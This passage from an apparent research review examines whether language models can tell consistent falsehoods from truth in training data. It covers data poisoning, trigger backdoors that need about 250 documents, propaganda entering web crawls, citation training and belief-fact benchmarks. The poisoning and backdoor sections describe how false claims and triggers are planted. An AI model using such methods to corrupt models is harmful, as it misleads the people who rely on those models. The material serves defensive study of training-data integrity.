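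The smaller models put some probability on wrong solutions that never appeared in training, so their very low shares don't mean that they preferred errors. On a related set of problems with no errors in the training data, the largest model put 99.7% of its probability on the right answer, but the smallest put only 64.1% on it.

The models showed no preference for the truth at any size when the false solutions followed a consistent rule. The last column covers only problems whose right and wrong solutions were equally long, because the false rule tended to produce slightly shorter solutions, which get more probability simply because they are shorter. On all problems, the share ran from 43.5% to 48.8%. The result was similar with real text. Krestnikov took paragraphs from Wikipedia and swapped names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models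 trained on equal amounts of original and altered text favoured the original in only 46 to 49% of pairs. The pairwise score is fair here because each paragraph had only one false version.

The models still did better with scattered errors than with consistent ones when they had to write their own solutions. At 86 million parameters, the model trained with random slips solved 52.8% of test problems, while the one trained with false rules solved 35.5%. As in the chess example, the right answer can be the most likely one simply because the errors are spread across different wrong answers.

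### Errors that a model can predict

Krestnikov at first thought that compression explained the difference. Training rewards a model for finding a short description of its data, and a list of random errors has no short description. If compression were the reason, a complicated false rule should do worse than a simple one. He ran two experiments to show this but has since withdrawn both as evidence.

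In the first experiment, he increased the number of false rules and drew one at random for each problem. Going from one rule to two raised the pairwise score from 47.0% to 79.1%, which had looked like strong support for the theory, but the right answer's share hardly changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. In the second experiment, he used a single false rule that stored 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers. When he counted only the wrong answer that appeared in training, the right answer's share in the largest model rose from 55.6% to 71.8% as the rule became more complicated. When he counted every wrong answer the rule could have given, the shares were 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, respectively.

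He has also dropped two other claims from the first version: that models assign slightly higher probability to consistent errors than to the truth, and that models of every size prefer the truth to random errors. The title still refers to the compression theory, but he now calls it an interpretation that his experiments don't establish.

The second experiment also produced an exception, in which models favored the right answer over a single consistent falsehood. The simplest false rule added the same number to the first multiplication in every problem. The largest model still assigned 55.6% of the probability to the right answer, and the smallest assigned it 62.6%. The rule left the rest of each solution correct, which may matter, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation.

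A later experiment suggests that it matters whether the model can predict the error. Each wrong answer was the correct product plus an amount from a fixed list of ten. In the easiest version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined the amount, and in harder versions the sum of two or three last digits did. For comparison, other models were trained with wrong answers drawn at random. The table gives the right answer's share. In every row but the last, this is measured against the same set of about 17 wrong answers per problem.

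| What determined the wrong answer | 418M | 474M | 1.12B | 2.16B | 3.08B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 56.8 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 54.5 | 56.6 |
| Three digits | 47.6 | 48.8 | – | – | – |
| Two digits | 48.6 | 49.2 | – | – | – |
| One digit | 44.7 | 43.4 | 43.8 | 43.1 | 43.7 |
| One false rule | 50.2 | 49.9 | 49.5 | 50.7 | 49.3 |

The gap between unpredictable errors and the most predictable ones was 11 to 13 points at every model size. It did not shrink with a sevenfold increase in parameters, although even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards.

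A share below 50% doesn't show that the models preferred the false answers. In the 474-million-parameter model, the right answer still held 65.1% when compared only with the wrong answer that the digit picked out. The rest of the share it lost went to other wrong answers, so the models may just have been less confident in their arithmetic. We can't tell from the saved results. The two groups of models also trained on different problems, which makes them harder to compare.

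These results give reason to doubt that training will expose organized falsehood, because a conspiracy theory is predictable in much the same way. Someone who knows the demolition theory can guess what its supporters will say about a new photograph of the building, but would find it much harder to guess an honest mistake about the building's height.

They also limit what other work on truth signals can show. Ravfogel and colleagues trained networks that learned to separate true documents from false ones, but the false attributes in their artificial language were random. They acknowledge that false versions of a real claim follow a pattern. Networks that learned where to direct their attention developed the truth signal even when 99.9% of the training documents were true, although it appeared later in training. They did not develop it when all the documents were true. This bears on filtering,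 because a model may need to see some false text to learn to recognize it.

### How often the falsehood appears

Language models give a consistent falsehood about the same probability as the truth when the two are equally common in the training text, and a higher probability when the falsehood is more common. In Krestnikov's experiments, models gave the false rule the higher probability in 72% of pairs when it accounted for 60% of the solutions, and in 90% when it accounted for 80%.

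Random errors must outnumber correct solutions by a much larger margin to mislead a model. When each problem appeared with one correct solution and four different random errors, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution a share of 36.1%, compared with 20% for a model that copied frequencies. Four wrong documents are therefore much less likely to mislead a model if they contradict each other than if they agree.

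All of these models started with no knowledge. But when a developer updates an existing model on new text, the model already knows most of the facts in question. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, tested how much this knowledge protects the model. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) on text about 52 well-known facts, written in styles such as news reports, forum posts and academic prose. A set proportion of the text gave one particular false answer, such as Marseille for the capital of France.

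When a tenth of the text was false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9% of the time. This rose to 27 to 33% when half was false, and to more than 55% when nine tenths or more was false, reaching about 64% in the largest model. So prior knowledge seems to have helped when true and false text were equally common, but the models still usually gave the false answer when false text was far more common.

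The models seldom became unsure as false answers replaced true ones. The share of unclear answers stayed at roughly 25 to 35%, and the replacement often happened quite suddenly after a long period without change. When all the text was false, a visible shift began after only about 100,000 tokens. Answers shifted more on concrete, very familiar facts than on specialized ones, although one might expect familiarity to protect a fact. However, the extra training used only text about the 52 facts, and the team mostly measured which of two answers a model preferred, which is a weaker test than belief in the sense used here requires.

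Frequency doesn't fully determine which facts models learn in ordinary pretraining either. *LMEnt* (2025) found that, between checkpoints, models forgot about 5% of the facts that had appeared more than a thousand times in that interval and learned about 8% of those that had appeared ten times or fewer. Learning may also depend on when a fact appears and how the text refers to its subject.

### Formal style as a clue

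Style could be another sign of falsehood. If careful writers tend to be right, a model might learn to give more weight to careful writing. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested for this in Llama 2 7B, which is now very dated. They invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting sets of facts, including a birth date, a university and an employer. One set appeared in five texts in one style, and the other in five texts in a different style. They then finetuned the model on all the texts and checked which version of each fact it gave the higher probability.

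| Styles in conflict | Facts on which the model favoured the first style |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Good and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |

The model still favoured newspapers over novels when the test sentences were written like a novel, so it wasn't just matching styles. Among Pythia models, larger ones had a stronger preference for newspapers over social media. The scores are pairwise, but Krestnikov's objection is weak here because each fact had one version on each side.

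Li and colleagues suspected that models favour formal text because it more often agrees with the rest of their training data. To test this, they put the names of invented newspapers, divided into two groups, in front of some texts. They then added plain texts, nine tenths of which agreed with the first group. The model came to favour that group when it had no other evidence about a person, even when the groups differed only in whether the paper's volume number was above or below 1,000. The model's preference for newspapers over novels also disappeared when the plain texts agreed equally often with both, and reversed when nine tenths of them agreed with the novels.

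So the model had learned to favour whatever style goes with the majority, which helps only if the majority is right. Anyone who wants to mislead a model can also write formally. Later experiments by Slocum and colleagues suggest that signs of authority have little effect when many documents repeat a claim.

### Poisoned training data

In the experiments above, falsehoods make up a large part of what the model reads on a subject. Someone who wants to plant a false claim in a real model, by what researchers call *poisoning* the data, controls only a tiny part of its training text. Two quite different results from 2025 suggest that this may be enough.

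Alber and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training dataset. Even a small amount could produce harmful models, according to PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government summary of the study. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that misinformation making up 0.001% of the dataset increased harmful completions by 4.8% in response to adversarial prompts. Scores on standard language tests stayed the same, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the problem.

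A small percentage of a training dataset can still be a lot of text. In a dataset of a trillion tokens, 0.001% is 10 million tokens, or 20,000 documents of 500 tokens each. Slocum and colleagues usually needed only 2,000 to 10,000 documents of that length to make a model believe a claim, although they used them for finetuning.

Alber and colleagues detected false claims by checking the model's output against a database of established medical relationships. The check caught about 92% of the unsafe responses, and about four fifths of the responses it flagged were unsafe. It depends on a reference that somebody has already verified, so it doesn't show that a model could find the errors by itself.

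In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. To teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase, they mixed in documents that began with ordinary text, continued with the trigger and ended in gibberish. A hundred such documents had no clear effect, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

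The experiment planted a reaction to a phrase, and the models had no true claim to give up, so it is weak evidence that 250 articles can change what a model believes, though people sometimes cite it for that. A trigger phrase presumably appears almost nowhere else, so nearly all the text a model reads about what follows it comes from the attacker, however much other text there is. Most false claims have to compete with other text on the same question. If 250 articles say that explosives destroyed a building and 50,000 say that fire did, the false ones make up about 0.5% of the text on the question, but they would make up all of it if nobody else had written about the building.

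The effect of a trigger can also fade. In a related experiment, Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German when the trigger appeared, then continued training on clean text. The trigger's success rate slowly fell, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned documents.

For a false claim, variety seems to matter as well as volume. Slocum and colleagues compared training on 40,000 different documents with the same amount of training on 2,000 repeated documents. The smaller set worked well for plausible claims. For one egregious claim, belief on a test with open-ended questions was 80% with the larger set but 50% with the smaller one. Reposting the same hoax may therefore be enough to spread a believable falsehood, while an absurd one needs many versions. Writing many versions used to be expensive, but a language model can now do it cheaply.

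### Disinformation that reaches the training data

Several campaigns already publish on the scale of these experiments. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, has used AI tools to publish millions of pieces of propaganda. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for its articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web from which many developers take training text. The archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

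An article in the archive isn't necessarily in any model's training data, because developers remove duplicates and filter what they download. To check for traces in a model, DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening sentence of an article and tested whether the model could continue it word for word. The model reproduced almost all of a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, which the archive had saved at least 17 times that year. It reproduced nothing from the main site of Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. Most Pravda articles were published after December 2023, when this model's training data ends.

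DFRLab concludes that Pravda's articles will almost certainly skew future models, but its tests don't establish this. A model that has memorized an RT article well enough to recite it may still answer a question about the laboratories correctly. The contrast with Doppelgänger also suggests that luck and filtering affect which propaganda reaches the training data. The archive has no text from some Chinese propaganda sites because their pages load it with a script that the archive's crawler doesn't run.

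Campaigners may not need their own websites to get text into training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines whether attackers can do so by placing it on ordinary websites that accept content from third parties. All three formats tested, including some designed to be harder to notice, strongly affected base models. A blocklist of propaganda sites would miss text planted this way.

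The clearest sign that organized text shapes real models comes from state control of national media. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues combine six studies and conclude that this control already affects models through their training data. They found, for example, that models describe governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less media freedom. The stories that state-controlled media publish are consistent, and they can be the most common version of events in their language.

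*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering the data before training rather than relying on training to detect false text. The paper argues that Russian-language web text on certain topics disproportionately reflects one state-endorsed view because the law suppresses the alternatives. The developers therefore removed sites on public and custom blocklists and filtered the remaining Russian text by topic. Filtering by topic also removes some accurate reports.

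### Disinformation that reaches the search results

Many reports of "poisoned" chatbots are about web search rather than training. A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a false article published that morning, before any model could have trained on it. Blocking the site from the search results would stop this, whereas the effect of training on a false article is harder to remove.

Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during that year's Latvian parliamentary election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The figure didn't rise before the election, and the researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources. An answer can also cite a source to rebut it.

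A model that searches the web can also find false claims on subjects that few other sources cover. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), GDI, a group that rates news sites for disinformation risk, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Each model repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of its 128 relevant answers. GDI chose the subjects because they lacked coverage, so the figure doesn't measure how often the models repeat such claims when answering ordinary questions.

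Some sites are apparently written for chatbots. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website for a fake US think tank that published over half a million words in nine days, including about a hundred reports, to get chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments. According to a researcher it cites, the Israeli government paid the advertising firm behind the site nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. The column warns that such text becomes a permanent part of the models, but it offers no measurements. The missing traces of Doppelgänger show that publishing a lot of text doesn't guarantee that models will learn it.

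### What a model could detect unaided

A model can probably filter out unrelated mistakes without help. The mistakes differ from one another, so the right answer remains the most common one, and training may make the mistakes slightly less probable still. In most of the experiments, models did not filter out a consistent false story this way. If a model rejects the demolition theory, it is probably because most of what it read about the building gives another explanation. If AE911Truth and its supporters had written most of the text on the subject, the same training would probably have produced a model that accepted their theory.

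However, falsehoods about the real world are much more likely than a false rule in algebra to conflict with other things a model knows. For example, explosives powerful enough to cut the building's critical column would have been heard half a mile away, so a model that knows how loud such blasts are has some reason to doubt the story. Absurd claims take more documents to plant than plausible ones, which suggests that such conflicts make a model slower to believe a claim. But models still came to believe absurd claims once there were enough documents, and a careful hoax will avoid such conflicts.

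A model is therefore least likely to detect plausible falsehoods that dominate the text on their subject, either because a government suppresses the alternatives or because nobody else has covered the subject. Text in other languages may help in the first case, though Churina and colleagues found that changes in a model's beliefs carry over only imperfectly from one language to another.

Consistency is also a poor guide to rare true claims. If only one unreliable article reports what an official said, an accurate quotation appears no more often than a one-off mistake, so frequency can't distinguish them.

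## Can a model credit a quotation to its speaker and not to the article?

If only one article carries a quotation, the speaker's identity is the best remaining clue to whether the quoted claim is true. To use this clue, a model has to distinguish the claim, the speaker and the publisher. For example, the AE911Truth article quotes both NIST and Chandler, who are not equally reliable sources on what happened.

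A model might remember that the article mentioned free fall but forget that NIST made the measurement, or remember Chandler's opinion but treat it as a finding. In the Bayesian example at the start, a reader who mistook a quotation for the writer's own opinion lost most of the evidence. Labels and filters usually don't distinguish quotations from the writer's opinions either, because they apply to the whole article.

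### Training a model to cite its sources

Ordinary training text seldom identifies the document a fact came from. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) gave every training document an identifier and taught a model to cite it. They wrote 100,000 short documents, each with facts about two to four invented people, such as where they worked or studied. Each identifier joined the first three letters of those people's surnames, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh".

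They trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on all the documents. They then finetuned it to answer questions with citations, using only half the documents, and tested it on the other half. During the test, the model could choose only identifiers that existed.

The position of the identifier strongly affected how well the model cited documents. When the identifier appeared once, at the start or end of a document, the model learned the facts but was poor at citing their source. When it followed every sentence, the model's first choice of document was right for 47.3% of the questions it had answered correctly. Khalifa and colleagues suspect that the model associates a single identifier with the whole document, so it can't retrieve the identifier from one fact. An identifier at the end worked reasonably well if the model recited the rest of the document before citing it.

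The model also needed to see each document in several versions, with the sentences in a different order each time. Copying the facts into other documents improved its answers but not its citations. Documents with more facts were harder to cite.

Real text is harder still. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models on Wikipedia, web pages, scientific papers and newly invented documents, using titles as identifiers. With the title at the end of each passage, the 7-billion-parameter model's citations were right only 2.4% of the time on questions about the scientific papers, and equally rarely on the invented documents. Putting the title after every fact barely helped.

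Their remedy, *active indexing*, adds synthetic questions and answers to the training text. Some questions name a document and ask about its contents. Others require the model to combine several documents and cite the right one for each statement. The method raised the share of correct citations to 32.6% for the papers and 24.4% for the invented documents. The added text contained about seven times as many tokens as the original.

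Another test on the invented documents shows why attaching a title isn't enough. The table gives the percentage of cases where the model named the right document.

| Training | Given the whole document | Given part of it | Given a question and the model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title at the end | 27.0 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| Title at the end, more repetition | 74.6 | 10.6 | 6.0 |
| Active indexing | 95.2 | 72.8 | 54.2 |

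Repetition taught the model to recognize a whole document but made it slightly worse at citing the source of an answer. Similarly, in the results on warnings, models learned to reject false claims by training on answers that rejected them, while a notice attached to the text had little effect. In both cases, a model seems to need practice using information about a document.

The model seems to do more than guess a title that sounds right. About 40% of its citations were right even when many other titles were closer in meaning to the answer than the correct one, compared with 56% when the correct title was an easy guess.

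Both teams taught models to cite documents and not speakers. A model trained this way on the AE911Truth article might correctly cite it for the free-fall measurement, and a sensible user would trust the measurement less than if the model had credited NIST. The same kind of training could presumably teach a model to answer "NIST measured it, and AE911Truth reported it", but the training questions would have to cover both.

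*Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation* (2025) describes a related attempt to have models cite both retrieved text and their own knowledge. It reports that source quality matters, but its low-quality source was Wikipedia text rewritten in the style of Reddit, so the comparison tests bad style more than bad information.

### Quoting trusted text word for word

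A model could also avoid the problem by repeating only trusted text. In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2025) trained models to quote Wikipedia from memory, so that a user could check an answer by searching for its exact words. In their method, Quote-Tuning, a model writes several answers to each question, and the researchers score each answer by the share of its 25-character strings that also occur in Wikipedia. They then pair a high-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one of similar length and train the model to prefer the high-scoring one.

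On questions that people had typed into Google, the average score of Llama 2 7B Chat rose from 34.9% to 54.5%. Its truthfulness on TruthfulQA also rose, from 54.2% to 61.8%, although the training did not directly reward truth. The model gave slightly fewer informative answers and lost less than two points on each of four tests of general ability. In one example, the original model named LeBron James as the player with the most NBA Most Valuable Player awards, and the trained model correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar.

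However, the score doesn't depend on who said the words. Wikipedia describes many false beliefs to attribute or refute them. If an article contains "Chandler argues that explosives brought down the building", a model could leave out the first three words and still score highly. The 25-character strings are only about four or five words long, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't distinguish many short quotations from a few long ones. A better score for this purpose would count a quotation only if the model also credited it to its speaker.

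### Telling "she believes it" from "it is true"

To learn a quotation properly, a model has to distinguish reporting a claim from making it. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested this with a benchmark called KaBLE. In one task the user states a belief and asks about it: "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The answer is yes whether or not p is true. When p was false, models confirmed the user's belief only 54.4% of the time, compared with about 81% when the believer was someone else, as in "James believes that p".

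A later version covered 24 models and 13,000 questions. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards were still 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. When the false belief was someone else's, the newer models' accuracy fell by only 1.6%, compared with 15.5% for older models. The second result is more relevant to quotations in articles, which report other people's claims, and it suggests that newer models can read such reports correctly.

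Models seem to have trouble with first-person beliefs because they tend to correct people. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) tested ten open models on the task, using 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 points lower for false claims than for true ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember". With "I seriously doubt", it reversed, and accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims.

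When the models reasoned about whether a false claim was true, they answered the question about the user's belief correctly 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% when they reasoned in other ways. To test whether fact-checking caused the errors, the researchers also varied the instructions. On statements with phrases such as "I believe" and "I think", telling the models not to fact-check raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, and telling them to fact-check lowered it to 37.2%. The models could mostly do the task, but they were answering whether the claim was true instead of whether the user believed it. A model with this habit might deny that Chandler said something because what he said is false.

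The choice of verb can also suggest whether a reported claim is true. "NIST acknowledges that the building was in free fall" presents the free fall as a fact, while "Chandler thinks" allows that Chandler may be wrong. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* tested 41 open models on stories about what a character knows. Both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief when the story said "John thinks" than when it described where John looked. Only 34% of the models were sensitive to what a character could be expected to know, though larger models did better.

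Models have more trouble keeping track of what several people know over a conversation. *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* describes a rerun of FANToM, a 2023 benchmark in which people leave and rejoin conversations and so miss some of what the others say. On the strictest measure, which requires a model to answer every question about a scenario correctly, GPT-4 scored 12.3 in 2023 and GPT-5.5 scored 67.4 in the rerun. Humans scored 87.5. The rerun used a fifth of the scenarios and a different grader, and at least one of the official answers was debatable. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 assumed that a man who joined late knew a story told before he arrived.

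### How a model separates a belief from reality

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) looked for the mechanism inside open models. They used prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", then asked either what Anna thinks or what colour the cup is. In a related test, models had to work out a character's belief from what the character saw. Three models with 3 billion parameters failed or were unreliable, and three with about 7 billion succeeded.

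The researchers then copied a small part of a model's activations from one prompt into another. In the first prompt, Anna believes the cup is red, and in the second, she believes it is blue. After the copy, the model answers "red" to the second prompt. The copied activations therefore hold the believed colour, and the researchers call them a *slot*.

The slot does not mark beliefs differently from facts. Changing it affected answers about reality roughly as strongly as answers about belief. A separate set of activations, which the researchers call a *router*, appears when the model reaches the question. The router determines whether the model answers with Anna's belief or the real colour. Swapping in the router from the other prompt changed which of the two the model reported, but did not bring in that prompt's colour.

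This might help explain why models that understand an attribution when reading can lose it in training. If training strengthened the association between the cup and the colour blue but stored nothing about whose belief it was, the model would later state the belief as a fact. Steele and colleagues didn't test this, and they worked only with fixed weights, simple sentences and a few colours.

Even a model that identifies the speaker correctly may give the speaker too much weight. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), Gemma and Qwen models answered multiple-choice questions after reading the choice of a "predictor" with a stated accuracy. If the predictor is right with probability $r$ and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, its choice should multiply the odds of that option against any other by

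$$\frac{r}{(1-r)/3} = \frac{3r}{1-r}.$$

When the predictor is 25% accurate, its prediction should make no difference, and when it is 0% accurate, the model should rule out the predicted option. In both cases, the models still moved substantially towards the predictor's choice, even though they had been told exactly how unreliable the predictor was. Readers of real articles seldom have that information.

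### How people remember sources

People also confuse sources. Psychologists distinguish *item memory*, remembering that one has encountered something, from *source memory*, remembering where, when and how. The leading theory is the source monitoring framework, which Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out in 1993. As *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) summarizes it, people infer a memory's source from qualities such as perceptual detail, time and place, associated feelings, and traces of the thinking that produced it. For example, someone may remember hearing a claim about free fall but have to infer whether it came from an engineer or a campaign video.

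Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave six open models a task from this research. The models saw some complete word pairs and supplied the second word of others. When the researchers asked immediately who had supplied a word, the models always recognized their own. When the researchers asked only after a whole block of pairs, the models were right about 66% of the words they had been given and 48% of their own. Without feedback on their answers, the figures were 76% and 38%, so the models tended to attribute their own words to the user, a mistake similar to one people make.

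The resemblance is limited because the earlier pairs were still in the conversation. A model can process them again, whereas a person has to remember them. The experiment therefore shows how well models keep track of sources in a long prompt, not whether they retain sources from training.

People also learn both facts and errors from fiction, as Elizabeth Marsh and colleagues have found. Weil, Schul and Mayo (2019), in *Correction of Evident Falsehood Requires Explicit Negation*, review related work in which people who had known that the Pacific is the largest ocean got the question wrong after reading that it is the Atlantic. Readers were more likely to retain false details that were plausible or appeared in a realistic setting. They also seem to consider a source's credibility only after understanding a statement and comparing it with what they have in mind.

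In five experiments, Weil and colleagues compared obviously false sentences ("honey is made by butterflies") with explicit denials ("honey is not made by butterflies"). In one experiment, 250 people only judged whether the words were in grammatical order. Across the experiments, "butterflies" had a larger memory advantage over "bees" after the false sentence than after the denial. An explicit denial apparently brings the right answer to mind better than noticing that a sentence is false. However, the tests measured memory for words, and hardly anyone would have come to believe that butterflies make honey.

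These results suggest putting a correction in or next to the sentence it corrects, instead of at the top of the document. But models may not respond to denials as people do. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced their random tags with "is" and "is not", the difference in learning appeared on only one kind of question.

The *sleeper effect* differs from what happens when models ignore warnings. In this effect, people at first discount a message from a source they distrust, then find it more persuasive later because they forget the source faster than the message. It doesn't occur reliably, and it depends on people having discounted the message in the first place. Models finetuned on documents marked as false mostly show no such early doubt about plausible claims. Penman reports that a model can be trained to treat a claim as the content of false documents, but that further finetuning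 tends to undo this, which is a closer parallel to the sleeper effect.

A more basic difference is that a person usually reads an article once and may remember other things about the occasion, while a model may train on thousands of documents about the same claim and keep no usable record of any one of them. Human studies can suggest what to test in models, but we can't use them to predict the results.

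### A proposed experiment

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains a model on false articles containing true quotations and then measures belief in the quotations and the articles separately. The closest studies cover only parts of the problem. Slocum and colleagues varied how credible documents looked and whether they carried warnings, but all those documents supported the false story. The experiment with TechNews and BusinessNews used sources with different track records, but included no articles that quoted a speaker.

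The following design is a proposal, and its figures are illustrative. It varies whether the quoted claim is true, whether the article's publisher is reliable, and whether the speaker is reliable, which gives eight kinds of article.

The researchers would first create track records for invented publishers and speakers. The training text would include their statements on subjects the model already knows, and ordinary documents that give the right answers. Each statement would give one of two plausible answers. Reliable publishers and speakers would be right 90% of the time, and unreliable ones 50% of the time. Every publisher would quote both kinds of speaker equally often and always accurately, so a publisher's own error rate would not predict whether its quotations were accurate or whether the quoted claims were true.

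The researchers would then add articles about new subjects. Each article would state one claim directly and quote a speaker making a separate claim. The quoted claims would be obscure facts and false alternatives to which the model had initially assigned equal probability. Nothing else in the training text would show whether either claim was true.

After training, they would test whether the model believes the quoted claim and the article's own claim, using direct questions, related tasks, and challenges. They would also ask the model who made each claim, since it might remember the speaker without using the speaker's track record to judge the claim. The table compares how much a well-calibrated reader should believe each claim with how much a model would believe it if it judged every claim by the publisher.

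| Publisher | Speaker | Article's own claim, either reader | Quotation, calibrated reader | Quotation, model that judges by publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Reliable | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Reliable | Unreliable | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Unreliable | Reliable | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Unreliable | Unreliable | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The third row is the case of NIST's measurement in the AE911Truth article. A simple measure of whether the model credits the speaker is

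$$E_{\text{speaker}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(B_{RR} - B_{RU}) + (B_{UR} - B_{UU})\big],$$

where $B$ is the average belief in the quoted claim, the first letter stands for a reliable or unreliable publisher, and the second does the same for the speaker. The calibrated reader would score 40 points and the model that judges by publisher would score 0. A model that believed everything it read would also score 0, but it would believe the articles' own claims whoever published them.

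In this design, a quotation's truth shouldn't affect how much the model believes it, because the two versions start out equally likely and the sources give no further clue. If the model believed true quotations more than false ones from the same speaker, it would have to be drawing on other knowledge. That would mean a model can sometimes recognize a true quotation without relying on its source.

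Several comparisons would make the results easier to interpret:

- The same quoted claim in the article's own voice would show whether quotation marks and a speaker's name make any difference.
- The same article without the quotation would show whether an accurate quotation makes readers more inclined to believe the rest of it. A further version could choose quotations that seem to support the article's claim, as AE911Truth did.
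- Neutral questions about surrounding facts, like those Penman used, would show whether distrust had spread too far.
- Questions about unrelated made-up things would detect the general credulity that Nutter and colleagues found after finetuning.

The number of documents per claim should range from a few dozen to several thousand, because heavy repetition might hide a small effect of the speaker. Each article should appear in several wordings, since the citation experiments failed without enough variation. If the speaker made no difference, the researchers could add training questions about who made a claim and how far to believe it, then test the model on new speakers.

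The experiment should start with publishers that quote accurately, because this separates the speaker's reliability from the publisher's as cleanly as possible. A later experiment could have some publishers invent quotations. A calibrated reader would then give less weight to quotations from a reliable speaker in those publications, and the model would have to learn both how accurately each publisher quotes and how often the publisher's own claims are true.
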